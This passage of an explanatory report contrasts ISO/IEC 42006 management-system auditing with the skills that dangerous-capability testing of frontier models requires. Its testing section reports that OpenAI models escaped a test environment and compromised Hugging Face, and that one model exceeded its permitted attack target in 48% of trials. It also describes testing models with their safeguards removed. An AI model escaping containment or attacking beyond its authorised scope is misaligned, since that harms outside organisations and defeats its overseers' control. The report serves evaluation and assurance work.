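# Management-system certification and technical testing competence for frontier model evaluators

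## What do certification, testing and accreditation each vouch for?

ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in July 2025. A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. An AI management system (AIMS) is one that covers providing, developing or using AI. An earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets the requirements for an AIMS. A company seeking certification against ISO/IEC 42001 goes to an outside certifier, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what that certifier's auditors must know and which conflicts of interest the certifier must avoid.

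Frontier model evaluators are bodies outside the developer that test the most capable AI models, often for abilities that could cause severe harm. ISO/IEC 42006 contains no rules for them. People call both management-system auditing and model testing "assessment", "audit" or "third-party assurance", and a buyer or legislator who sees a certificate associated with a model can easily take it as evidence about the testing. In this report, "auditor" means someone who audits a management system, and "evaluator" means a body that tests models.

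### Four statements with four different subjects

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Someone must therefore first state the requirements, for instance in a regulation, standard or technical specification. The requirements apply to what ISO calls the object of conformity assessment, which can be a product, process, system, claim, person or whole organisation. Much of the confusion about AI credentials comes from mistaking a statement about one object for a statement about another.

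Management-system certification is a statement that the processes an organisation uses to run itself meet a standard. An auditor gathers information about the management system and judges how far it fulfils the requirements. Someone at the certification body then reviews the audit and decides whether to issue a certificate.

A product certifier attests that a product meets a standard. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (ISO/IEC 42006:2025) separates this from management-system certification by requiring every AIMS certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A product certifier may use an AIMS certificate within its own scheme to avoid duplicate testing, but certifying the product remains a separate decision.

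A test report gives the narrower statement that a particular test produced a particular result. In the ISO vocabulary, testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. ISO's *Conformity assessment* web page gives the blood test as an example. A test need not end in a pass or a fail. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, that result is a measured characteristic. It becomes a question of conformity only if somebody has stated a threshold, perhaps the developer in its own safety policy. Many capability tests stop at the measurement, which is one reason certification language suits them poorly.

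ISO defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that a conformity assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in performing specific activities. The accreditation body publishes a scope of accreditation, which lists the tasks or tests for which it has found the assessment body competent. A laboratory accredited only for measuring lead in water, for example, is not accredited to test for asbestos. Of the four statements, only accreditation is directly about the skill of whoever does the assessing.

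ISO defines certification as third-party attestation "with the exception of accreditation", so "certified" and "accredited" are not interchangeable, though people often treat them that way in everyday speech. Both terms may also seem to guarantee more than they do. A statement of conformity is meant to convey assurance, but according to ISO it "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

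In ISO's terms, a third party is independent of whoever provides the object being assessed and has no user interest in it. If an outside consultant runs a company's internal audits on its behalf and under its control, the work still counts as first-party. The same would apply to an outside evaluator that tested a model under the developer's control, even if the developer called the testing third-party. ISO lists regulators among its examples of second parties, which have a user interest, so a government testing institute may not strictly be a third party either. That doesn't necessarily make its results worse. ISO distinguishes independence (freedom from another's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome), and an evaluator could have more of one than the other.

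### Which standard governs which body

ISO writes separate requirements for each kind of assessing body.

| Standard (edition) | Body it governs | What that body's document is about |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), with ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) for AI | Certifiers of management systems | An organisation's processes meet a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 17025 (2017) | Testing and calibration laboratories | A test or measurement gave a certain result |
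| ISO/IEC 17020 (2026) | Inspection bodies | An examined item meets requirements, sometimes on professional judgement |
| ISO/IEC 17065 (2012) | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A product, process or service meets a standard |
| ISO/IEC 17024 (2026) | Certifiers of persons | An individual has a defined competence |

ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of all types of management systems, from quality to information security. Laboratories follow ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which applies to any organisation that performs laboratory activities, regardless of how many people it employs. Product certifiers follow ISO's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* (2012).

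European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards with the requirements for bodies performing* records that ISO published new rules for inspection bodies and for certifiers of persons in spring 2026. Unlike testing, inspection ends in a judgement on whether the examined item conforms. The new edition on certifying persons addresses the use of AI in the certification process, whatever the candidate's profession, and does not create a credential for people who test AI.

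None of these titles mentions dangerous capability testing. ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest, because an evaluator's work resembles laboratory work. People who want assurance about AI testing turn to ISO/IEC 42006, probably because it is the only entry in the table written specifically for AI, but it deals with management systems.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation is

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a protected network. Evaluators give the model relevant tasks and try to get its best performance, since a weak attempt would understate the danger. Developers run these tests themselves, as do several outside organisations. METR, a research non-profit in California, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Apollo Research, in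 London, looks for models that deceive or scheme against their operators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests for knowledge that would help someone engineer a pathogen, and Irregular, a security company, tests for skill at cyberattacks. The UK and US governments also have their own testers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

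### Two chains of trust

A certificate is worth about as much as the body that issued it, so it helps to ask who has checked that body, and who has checked the checker. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a real case. In January 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman, an American audit firm, had issued it. Schellman (2024) had announced the previous September that it was the first certifier with accreditation for this standard from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditation body. From the top, the chain runs:

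accreditation body (ANAB) → certifier (Schellman) → the developer's AI management system (Anthropic)

Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, according to Dougherty's *Standards and Conformity Assessment*, a set of slides from ANAB under an earlier name, which draws the same chain for a quality certificate. No higher authority certifies the accreditation bodies. They work through an international association and an agreement to recognise each other's results. Two older associations, one for certification and one for laboratories, filled this role until a single successor took over on 1 January 2026, according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations and strengthens worldwide* (2026).

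One weakness in the chain is that its top link, accreditation, is optional. ISO issues no certificates and does not require certifiers to be accredited, and it adds that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. ISO's *How to become a certification body* advises certifiers to work to ISO/IEC 17021-1 but lets them decide whether to seek accreditation. A reader therefore has to check whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from an accredited certifier. Schellman's accreditation and Anthropic's first certificate also both came before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, so neither can have been assessed against the published standard. This does not show that the audit was poor, but nobody can infer from the 2025 announcement that the auditors had met the competence rules ISO published six months later.

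A capability test has a shorter chain:

evaluator → model → reported result

The evaluator works with the model directly, which no link in the certificate's chain has to do. But the ISO scheme does not automatically place an accreditation body behind the evaluator. A reader who wants to trust the result has to rely on the evaluator's past work, published methods and staff, or, for UK AISI and CAISI, the government that runs it. These can be good reasons for trust. METR's published work, for example, lets outsiders challenge its methods, a benefit that a certificate does not provide. However, these reasons are informal, and a reader without technical training will struggle to weigh them.

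So accreditation gives good support to the certificate for the developer's processes, while tests of the model itself have little formal support. The accreditation behind the certificate does not extend to those tests. ANAB found Schellman competent to audit AI management systems, which implies nothing about the skill of a separate organisation that tries to get a model to write an exploit.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

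The most common case is a developer holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders. The claim about OpenAI needs some caution, because the company's *Trust Portal* for its ChatGPT services lists certification to the information security and privacy standards ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701, but not to 42001. Bologa also notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained their certificates for only parts of their AI operations, so a company's name on a certificate doesn't show which activities the auditor examined. A certificate is evidence that the developer has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but, as Bologa points out, it does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude.

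The certificate Anthropic announced covers its AI management system, of which testing is one part. The announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of the company's framework, and an auditor can ask about that testing. A reader could easily infer more from this wording, but the certificate is not a test report on any model, and it does not name or assess an outside evaluator.

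A certifier can also meet ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out criteria that accreditation bodies can use to assess certifiers. The usual evidence of this is an accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 work. According to CEPA, the UK Accreditation Service gave the British Standards Institution (BSI) the first such accreditation under its scheme in January 2026, and BSI reports that it also has one from ANAB. These accreditations are useful evidence about BSI's auditors. They support a developer's certificate only indirectly, by making the audit behind it more credible, and they have no bearing on an evaluator unless BSI has audited that evaluator. The phrase "accredited certification" is confusing because the accreditation belongs to the certifier, while the company that displays the certificate has only been certified.

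A management-system certificate is most likely to mislead when the evaluator itself holds it, whether for ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 9001 (quality) or ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). The certifier has audited the evaluator's management system, which is only part of its work, but a reader could reasonably assume that the audit covered its testing too. The certifier is accredited to audit management systems, and the auditor does not have to run or repeat a capability test before the certifier issues the certificate. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is still relevant when, for instance, a developer must decide whether to give the evaluator confidential access to an unreleased model. An ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation with named capability tests in its published scope would instead concern the evaluator's competence to carry out those tests, although on a website, next to a logo and the letters "ISO",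 the accreditation and the certificate could look almost the same.

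## What must an auditor know and do under ISO/IEC 42006?

Many clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 refer to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, so a certifier must follow both. Anyone can read the clauses on competence and impartiality in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) lists most of the AI rules beside the general ones in its checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

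The rules apply more to the certifier than to the individual auditor. The certifier must write down what its people need to know, check that they know it, and keep records that an accreditation body can examine.

### What each auditor must know and what the team may share

Certification involves three jobs. Someone reviews the client's application, chooses the audit team and decides how long the audit will take. The team carries out the audit. Someone who took no part in the audit then reviews the report, and the certifier decides whether to issue a certificate. For each job, clause 7.1.2 lists the subjects a person must know, but it leaves the certifier to define "the criteria and depth of knowledge and skills". Two certifiers could comply while expecting different amounts of technical knowledge from their auditors.

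Clause 7.1.3 then covers each subject in turn. For most subjects, it distinguishes what every auditor must know from what the team needs to know only collectively.

| Subject | Every auditor | The team between them |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing an AIMS | Applying knowledge of AI, management systems, audit principles, and the monitoring and measurement of an AIMS | Technical aspects of the activity under audit; tracing serious incidents back to the relevant part of the AIMS |
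| Standards and schemes | ISO/IEC 42001, how AIMS documents fit together, any certification scheme that applies | Every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and how organisations implement it |
| Law | No separate requirement | Legal obligations that apply to AI |
| AI concepts and methods | Basic concepts and vocabulary, the AI life cycle, governance roles | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias and, where relevant, information security |
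| Client's sector | The sector's terms, technologies, risks and practices; tools for managing AI | Codes of conduct and good practice on trustworthy AI; software development |
| Client's products and organisation | No separate requirement | How the organisation's structure affects its AIMS; algorithms, data science and machine learning |

The controls in Annex A are specific measures that an organisation either adopts or gives a reason for leaving out.

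Most of the technical material is in the right-hand column. Every auditor must understand the general concepts of AI and the stages of an AI system's life, for which ISO refers to ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 5338. The team must collectively know about algorithms and machine learning, but an individual auditor can leave this to a colleague. According to a note to clause 7.1.2, one person may not have all the necessary competences, and certifiers will normally assemble a group.

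Under the clause, every auditor must also understand "AIMS monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation". "Evaluation" here means checking whether a management system is working, whereas in AI safety it usually means testing a model. Clause 7.1.3 does not mention red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), building a benchmark or measuring a model's dangerous capabilities.

The requirement closest to safety work concerns incidents. If a client's chatbot had given a patient dangerous medical advice, for example, the audit team should be able to work out which part of the management system was involved. The risk assessment may never have considered medical questions, or it may have considered them without anyone acting on the findings. This takes investigative skill, but it starts from harm that has already happened, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation is meant to come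 before any harm.

The person who reviews the audit report needs essentially the same knowledge as the audit team. The person who makes the final certification decision can have more general knowledge, but only if a different employee has reviewed the report. Clause 7.1.3 also requires less of the person who reviews the application, who must know the relevant standards, the law, basic AI concepts and the client's sector. It does not require them to know about algorithms or machine learning. ISO/IEC 17021-1 has its own requirements for this job, which may narrow the gap. The lower requirement is still slightly odd, because the application reviewer works out which specialists the audit needs.

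### The experience an auditor needs

Clause 7.2.2.2 deals with an auditor's background. Before certifiers can use someone as an AIMS auditor, that person must have:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level, in any subject
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year "related to AI systems"
- at least 24 hours of training that included AIMS audits and audit management
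- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, within the last five years

The auditor must also keep this knowledge up to date. The work requirement leaves open whether the AI year can fall within the four years or must be additional. The clause also does not define "related to AI systems", so a year spent training models and a year spent reviewing contracts for AI products might both count.

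The auditing experience does not have to involve AI. ISO gives audits against ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) as examples. A more experienced auditor must supervise the work, which must include at least one surveillance audit (a check between certifications) and at least one initial certification or recertification.

These requirements don't allow a certifier to approve people from their CVs alone. Clause 7.2.2.1 requires a recognised AIMS-specific qualification and, where applicable, AIMS audits witnessed by another competent auditor. Under the general rules in the NABCB checklist, a competent evaluator must watch a new auditor conduct an audit before the certifier authorises them, and the certifier must then observe each auditor on site periodically. These observations are a good check of how well someone audits a management system, because that is the work being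 observed.

Under clause 7.2.2.3, a team leader must also have actively participated in every stage of at least three management-system audits, from scoping to the formal report. The leader must have done this under the supervision of an AIMS auditor who had conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

That requirement would have been hard to meet in July 2025, when ISO/IEC 42001 was only nineteen months old. ISO therefore included a transition rule that lets participation in three ISO/IEC 27001 audits replace participation in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits for up to two years after the year of publication, apparently until the end of 2027. The clause mentions three ISO/IEC 42001 audits only in connection with the supervisor, so it is unclear whether the substitute audits are the new leader's or the supervisor's. On either reading, someone whose auditing experience is all in information security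 could lead an AIMS audit in 2026.

This is a reasonable way to start a new profession, and the two standards share much of their structure. But a buyer may learn less from the phrase "led by a qualified AIMS auditor" before 2028 than afterwards.

### A data-protection specialist who qualifies

Suppose a law graduate spends four years in a company's data-protection office, then a year checking its customer-service chatbot for privacy problems. She takes a three-day course on auditing AI management systems and earns a recognised qualification. She then spends ten days as a trainee on ISO/IEC 27001 audits, including one initial certification and one surveillance audit, and an experienced auditor confirms that she can do the work.

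She now qualifies as an AIMS auditor if she has the individual knowledge in the table. She has never had to design, run or repeat a test of what a model can do.

A data protection specialist who qualifies as an AIMS auditor might be very good at the job. People in data protection spend much of their time on impact assessments, records and the question of who is responsible for what, all of which matter in an AIMS audit. But her qualification is not evidence that she could judge a test for bioweapons knowledge. Conversely, a machine-learning engineer who has spent five years testing models for dangerous capabilities, but has no auditing experience, does not qualify as an auditor.

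A defender of the standard could reply that no certifier should send the data-protection specialist to a frontier developer alone. The team as a whole must have the competence to cover everything in the scope of the client's AIMS, and clause 7.1.2 requires the certifier to set criteria for the "technical areas" within that scope. A technical area can be a field of AI, such as computer vision, natural language processing or data mining. It can also be an application, such as fraud detection, automated vehicles or healthcare, or a combination of the two. For a company that sells software for reading X-rays, the team would need people who understand both image recognition and healthcare.

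The certifier must make sure that the scope the client proposes includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A frontier developer that regards help with cyberattacks as one of its significant risks should therefore find it hard to leave the management of that risk out of the audit. Before accepting a client, the certifier must also check its own competence to do the work, and it must confirm the audit team's competence again before the main stage of the audit.

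I would be a mistake to dismiss this.

The audit team must cover the technical areas, but the certifier decides what those areas are and how much the team must know about them. A conscientious certifier would probably read the duty as a reason to bring in someone who understands capability testing. But ISO's examples of technical areas are kinds of AI and uses for it, and none is a way of testing a model. A certifier could also reasonably class a chatbot under natural language processing and appoint a specialist who has spent years on translation software. That specialist would know a lot about language models but might never have tested whether one can help with a cyberattack.

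The general rules require a certifier to publish information such as its audit processes and impartiality policy, but not its competence criteria or the make-up of its teams. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell which kind of specialist took part in an audit. An accreditation body can examine the certifier's criteria, and the client can ask for background information on each team member.

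### Keeping the auditor separate from the client

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certifier from offering management-system consultancy. Under clause 5.2.2 of ISO/IEC 42006, which applies this rule to AI, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. For instance, an audit firm that acts as a company's external data protection officer cannot also certify that company's AI management system.

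The certifier may not carry out internal audits for the client, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It may teach public courses if they contain only generic and publicly available information. It may also hold a preliminary meeting to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. During the audit, its auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions.

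Under the general rules in the NABCB checklist, someone who has given a client management-system consultancy should normally stay out of that client's audits for at least two years. The certifier must also review its sources of income to make sure that commercial pressure does not affect its decisions. Clients still pay for their own audits under both standards.

Clause 5.2.2 does not directly address whether a certifier could test a client's model as a separate service. Measurement without advice isn't obviously consultancy, but evaluators often suggest how a developer could fix the problems they find, and the clause forbids a certifier to recommend specific solutions for a client's AI systems. Selling both certification and capability testing to the same developer would therefore put a firm's impartiality at considerable risk, and it would be safer to sell only one.

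### Getting help from an evaluation organisation

Clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits outsourcing within the scope of ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so a certifier with no expertise in dangerous capabilities cannot outsource the audit itself to an organisation that has it. The general standard permits some outsourcing under conditions.

Clause 7.3 nevertheless lets a certifier use individual external auditors and technical experts. According to a note in the general standard, contracting individually with another organisation's employee does not count as outsourcing. A certifier that wanted METR's help in auditing a frontier developer could not outsource the capability-testing part of the audit to METR, but it could contract individually with one of METR's researchers as a technical expert.

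A technical expert advises the team under an auditor's direction and must have an auditor present during the audit. In that role, the researcher could explain which test records to ask for or point out that a developer's explanation made little sense. To act as an auditor, the researcher would need to meet the experience requirements in clause 7.2.2.2, including the ten days or three audits.

The certifier would also get only the researcher, without METR's software, computing arrangements or colleagues who check each other's work. A lone researcher may be enough for advice on a developer's procedures, but is a poor substitute for an evaluation team when the certifier needs to check whether the developer's test results are right.

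Conflicts of interest could make it difficult for a certifier to use the external experts who know most about a developer's testing. An external expert must tell the certifier about any current or past relationship with the organisation under audit, and the certifier may use the expert only if it can show that there is no conflict. A researcher whose employer had tested the developer's models would have to disclose this. If the researcher had personally helped to design the developer's risk-management process, the two-year waiting period would probably apply.

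A certifier can draw on an evaluator's knowledge in two other ways. It needs access to technical advice for all the areas it works in, and the general standard allows that advice to come from outside. This seems to allow an evaluation organisation to train auditors or help write competence criteria, as long as it does none of the auditing. The audit team can also read a report that the developer commissioned from an evaluator, since documents and records are ordinary audit evidence. The evaluator would be working for the developer, so the certifier would not have outsourced anything.

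### What the certificate may and may not appear on

Clause 8.2.2 requires an authorised person to sign the certificate. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, which is the document where the client lists the controls it applies or excludes and gives its reasons. The clause also requires a notice about labelling, so a developer with a certified AI management system cannot use the certificate to label its chatbot as certified.

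The general rules similarly prohibit clients from putting the certifier's mark on a product, its packaging or anywhere else it might suggest that the product conforms to a standard.

A certifier must not let its clients put its mark on laboratory test, calibration or inspection reports, a rule that matters particularly to evaluators. If an evaluator held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and published a report on a model's hacking ability, the certifier's logo should not be on that report. The reason for the rule is that the certifier has not checked the test. This applies equally to AI evaluators, although ISO wrote the rule with conventional laboratories in mind and someone might argue that an AI evaluator is not a laboratory.

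The certifier must put these restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the client. If the client makes misleading claims, the certifier can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the breach or go to court. A company can still truthfully announce that it has a certified AIMS, and readers of the announcement may never see the certificate or its notice.

Clause 5.3.2 requires the certifier to have insurance in proportion to its clients' turnover. A note similarly specifies that this insurance concerns failures to meet organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability.

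### How accreditation bodies apply the standard

Accreditation is optional, so a certifier that does not want it can ignore all these rules. BSI (2025), which sells the standard and certifies companies, tells certifiers that they now need to comply with ISO/IEC 42006. In practice, the pressure to comply comes from the accreditation bodies.

Some accreditation bodies began their programmes before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. The Singapore Accreditation Council announced in *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* that it would assess certifiers against the final draft and update its requirements when the standard was published. The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while the standard was still in draft. It then started moving that accreditation to the published text and decided to assess all new applicants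 against that text, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025).

In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the published standard and ANAB's own Accreditation Rule 59 among its accreditation documents. In India's assessment checklist, the certifier names the document that addresses each clause, and the board's assessors record whether it complies.

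BSI's accreditation from the UK Accreditation Service followed a pilot programme, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). By March 2026 the Dutch accreditation body had also accredited BSI, and BSI (2026) described itself as the first certifier to hold British, American and Dutch accreditation. Accreditation bodies are trying to apply the rules consistently. The UK service hosts a course on ISO/IEC 42006, and AIQI Consortium's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course* says the Dutch, Australian and Israeli accreditation bodies helped develop it.

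International recognition separates auditing from testing in the same way. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) runs an arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise each other's work. APAC (2026) lists AI management systems as a branch of management-system certification, along with others such as food safety and anti-bribery, and lists testing under ISO/IEC 17025 separately.

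The Canadian pilot assessed organisations against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and separately reviewed individual AI products and services. The lesson for how much an auditor should know, as Sartoretto reports it, is that the standard is "intentionally general" and that, where risks are higher, certifiers should combine it with a scheme for the particular sector or application. Such schemes already exist for forestry and food safety, where they add testable criteria and rules for sampling.

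Clause 7.1.2 requires certifiers to apply any competence requirements set by a certification scheme built on ISO/IEC 42001. A government or a group of developers could therefore write a scheme for frontier models that required at least one member of each audit team to have run dangerous capability evaluations. Certifiers working under it could no longer decide that a general knowledge of language models was enough.

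## What skills does testing for dangerous capabilities take?

A certification scheme that required people to have run dangerous capability evaluations would have to specify what running one involves. A good example is UK AISI's test of whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, could attack a company's network by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test in enough detail to follow it from beginning to end.

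### What the written guidance covers

Evaluators have some official guidance, though most of it concerns simpler tests than those for dangerous capabilities. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on benchmark tests that software runs and scores. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names technical staff, including those at third-party evaluators, as the main audience and says that such tests cannot meet every objective.

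*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, builds on that draft with guidance for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance explains how to choose an existing test, set it up, run it and find the bugs. It doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps human users, or tests of agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps.

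The UK test used an agent and a purpose-built task, and the guidance covers neither. The Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and its members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST released a separate draft in August 2026 with a four-stage method for designing new tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports. For now, someone who follows the Network's guidance fully may still have to learn much of dangerous capability testing from colleagues.

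### Deciding what to test

An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what the model would contribute. Evaluators then have to define the exact ability they want to measure. The French institute in the Network recommends asking even earlier what decision the work will inform and which results would change it.

UK AISI already had a large set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines. A model that can do every step separately might still lose track halfway through, so the institute needed a test of a whole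 attack.

The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Designing such a test requires people who know how companies arrange their networks and how intruders move through them. A test about pathogens would similarly require biologists who had done the relevant laboratory work. A good software engineer without that background could build a test that runs perfectly but includes a step no real attacker would take.

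Even specialists can measure something other than what they intended. UK AISI has a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", for attacks on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. The Network advises evaluators to measure the components of an ability separately, partly to avoid this problem.

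### Getting the model's best performance

Evaluators call this work elicitation. It can involve better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing power, all of which a determined attacker might also try.

UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on each attempt at the simulated network. The model was still making more progress with more tokens at that limit, so AISI expects that a higher limit would produce better results. Its published figures therefore probably understate what the model can do.

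The clearest recent demonstration of elicitation comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. The model plays through a harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game and controls what the model can remember.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly on these games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest part, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

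A developer has an interest in finding that its model deserves a higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found an even larger difference itself. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next flagship model had a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Those two scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the harness explains nearly all of the gap, since the scores at the maximum level were 62.7% and 98.6%.

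More reasoning didn't always raise the score, either. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 17.5% with reasoning set to low. An evaluator who had tried only the low setting would have reported 17.5% for a model that can complete almost everything in the benchmark.

ARC Prize publishes both results because the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between developers, while the other harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. For a dangerous capability, the second result is usually more important, since OpenAI's memory features are available to its ordinary customers, including any criminals among them.

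Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, some of the improvement will be luck. The Network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" and recommends splitting the questions into three groups. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 3 to get familiar with the model and 75 to improve the prompts, then report results only on the remaining 22. This works well for a long list of questions but is much harder with one 32-step simulation, because the evaluator has nothing comparable to set aside unless it builds a second simulated network.

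Elicitation also depends on what the developer provides. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. An evaluator with only the public version can easily mistake a refusal to answer for an inability to answer.

### Keeping the model inside the test

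To test a model's hacking ability, an evaluator has to give it real tools and a target, and make sure it can't reach anything else. This takes network engineering and security skills. Someone must decide which addresses the model can contact and which passwords it might find, and then watch what it does. Cutting off the internet also stops the model from looking up the answers.

More than once in 2026, a misconfigured evaluation let models reach real organisations outside the test. In one case, the test caused some of the harm that capability testing is meant to prevent. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

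OpenAI has since built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. These self-reported results from a single test are no reason to relax containment. An outside evaluator will often be the first to test a new model, before anyone has good evidence of how it behaves under pressure.

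I doubt that containment can be separated from test design and left to the IT department. The person who designs a hacking test decides what the model needs access to, and every extra connection that makes the test more realistic gives the model another possible way out. Evaluators also try to get the model's strongest performance, sometimes with its safeguards removed, so an error in the set-up can do more damage than the same error in ordinary software testing.

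### Running the test often enough

Language models give different answers to the same request, so one attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at the simulated company network, and the model completed the whole attack in three of them.

If the model's true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the chance that one attempt fails is 0.7, and the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.7ⁿ.

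| Number of attempts | Calculation | Chance of seeing no success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.7¹⁰ | about 3% |

An evaluator who made one attempt would miss the capability 70% of the time. Even if the task were well designed, the software had no mistakes and the report were honest, a reader could still come away thinking that the model cannot carry out the attack.

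If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, the model would fail all ten attempts almost half the time, and the evaluator would miss the capability. Ten failures wouldn't rule out a substantial ability either, since a model with a true rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row in about one of every twenty evaluations.

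Comparisons need the same caution. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month later, and that it completed the company network in six of ten attempts. The earlier version had completed it in three of ten. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the newer version is better. It probably is better, though, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

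More attempts cost more money. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to get its 62.7% score for Astra. An evaluator with a small budget may have to choose between many short attempts and a few long ones, and the Network considers it an open question what such evaluators should prioritise. It recommends calculating in advance how many test items are needed to detect an effect. Better statistical methods can also extract more information from the same data. NIST applied generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

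### Scoring the results and comparing them with people

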